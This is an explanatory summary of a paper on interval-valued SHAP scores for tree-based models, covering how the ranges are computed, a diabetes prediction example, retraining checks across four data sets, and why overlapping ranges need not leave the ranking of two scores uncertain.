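*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* gives each score a range that shows how far it could move if a few more cases with unknown outcomes joined the training data while the tree kept all its splits. The range doesn't describe sampling error, because the scores are exact for a given tree and reference set. If 20 of the 60 training cases in a leaf are positive, the leaf predicts 20/60. With one more case, it would predict either 20/61 or 21/61. The user chooses the number of extra cases, and the method finds the placements among the leaves that raise and lower each score the most.

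With two extra cases, the method gave these ranges for a patient whom a tree predicted not to have diabetes.

| Feature | Size of score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 |
| Body mass index | 0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 |
| Age | 0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 |

The ranges for glucose and body mass index overlap, so either could rank first, but both are well above the range for age. Averaging over random placements of the extra cases, instead of taking the worst placement, narrows the ranges enough that they no longer overlap.

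Real retraining can also change the splits, so the researchers retrained each model on 100 resampled versions of its training data and checked whether the features with the widest ranges were also those whose scores moved most. Across four data sets, the rank correlation between range width and score movement was 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests but only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. A high correlation means that the method identifies the fragile scores, not that the ranges are wide enough to contain the retrained scores.

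The order of two scores can be certain even when their ranges overlap, because the scores may move together. Suppose the bank knows only that the interaction between B and C lies somewhere between 0 and 5. B's score then ranges from 0 to 2.5 and C's from 2 to 4.5, so the ranges overlap. But each score includes half of that interaction, so C's score is exactly 2 higher whatever the interaction's size. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* therefore recommends computing a range for the difference between two scores, although its own experiments use the simpler method of comparing the separate ranges.
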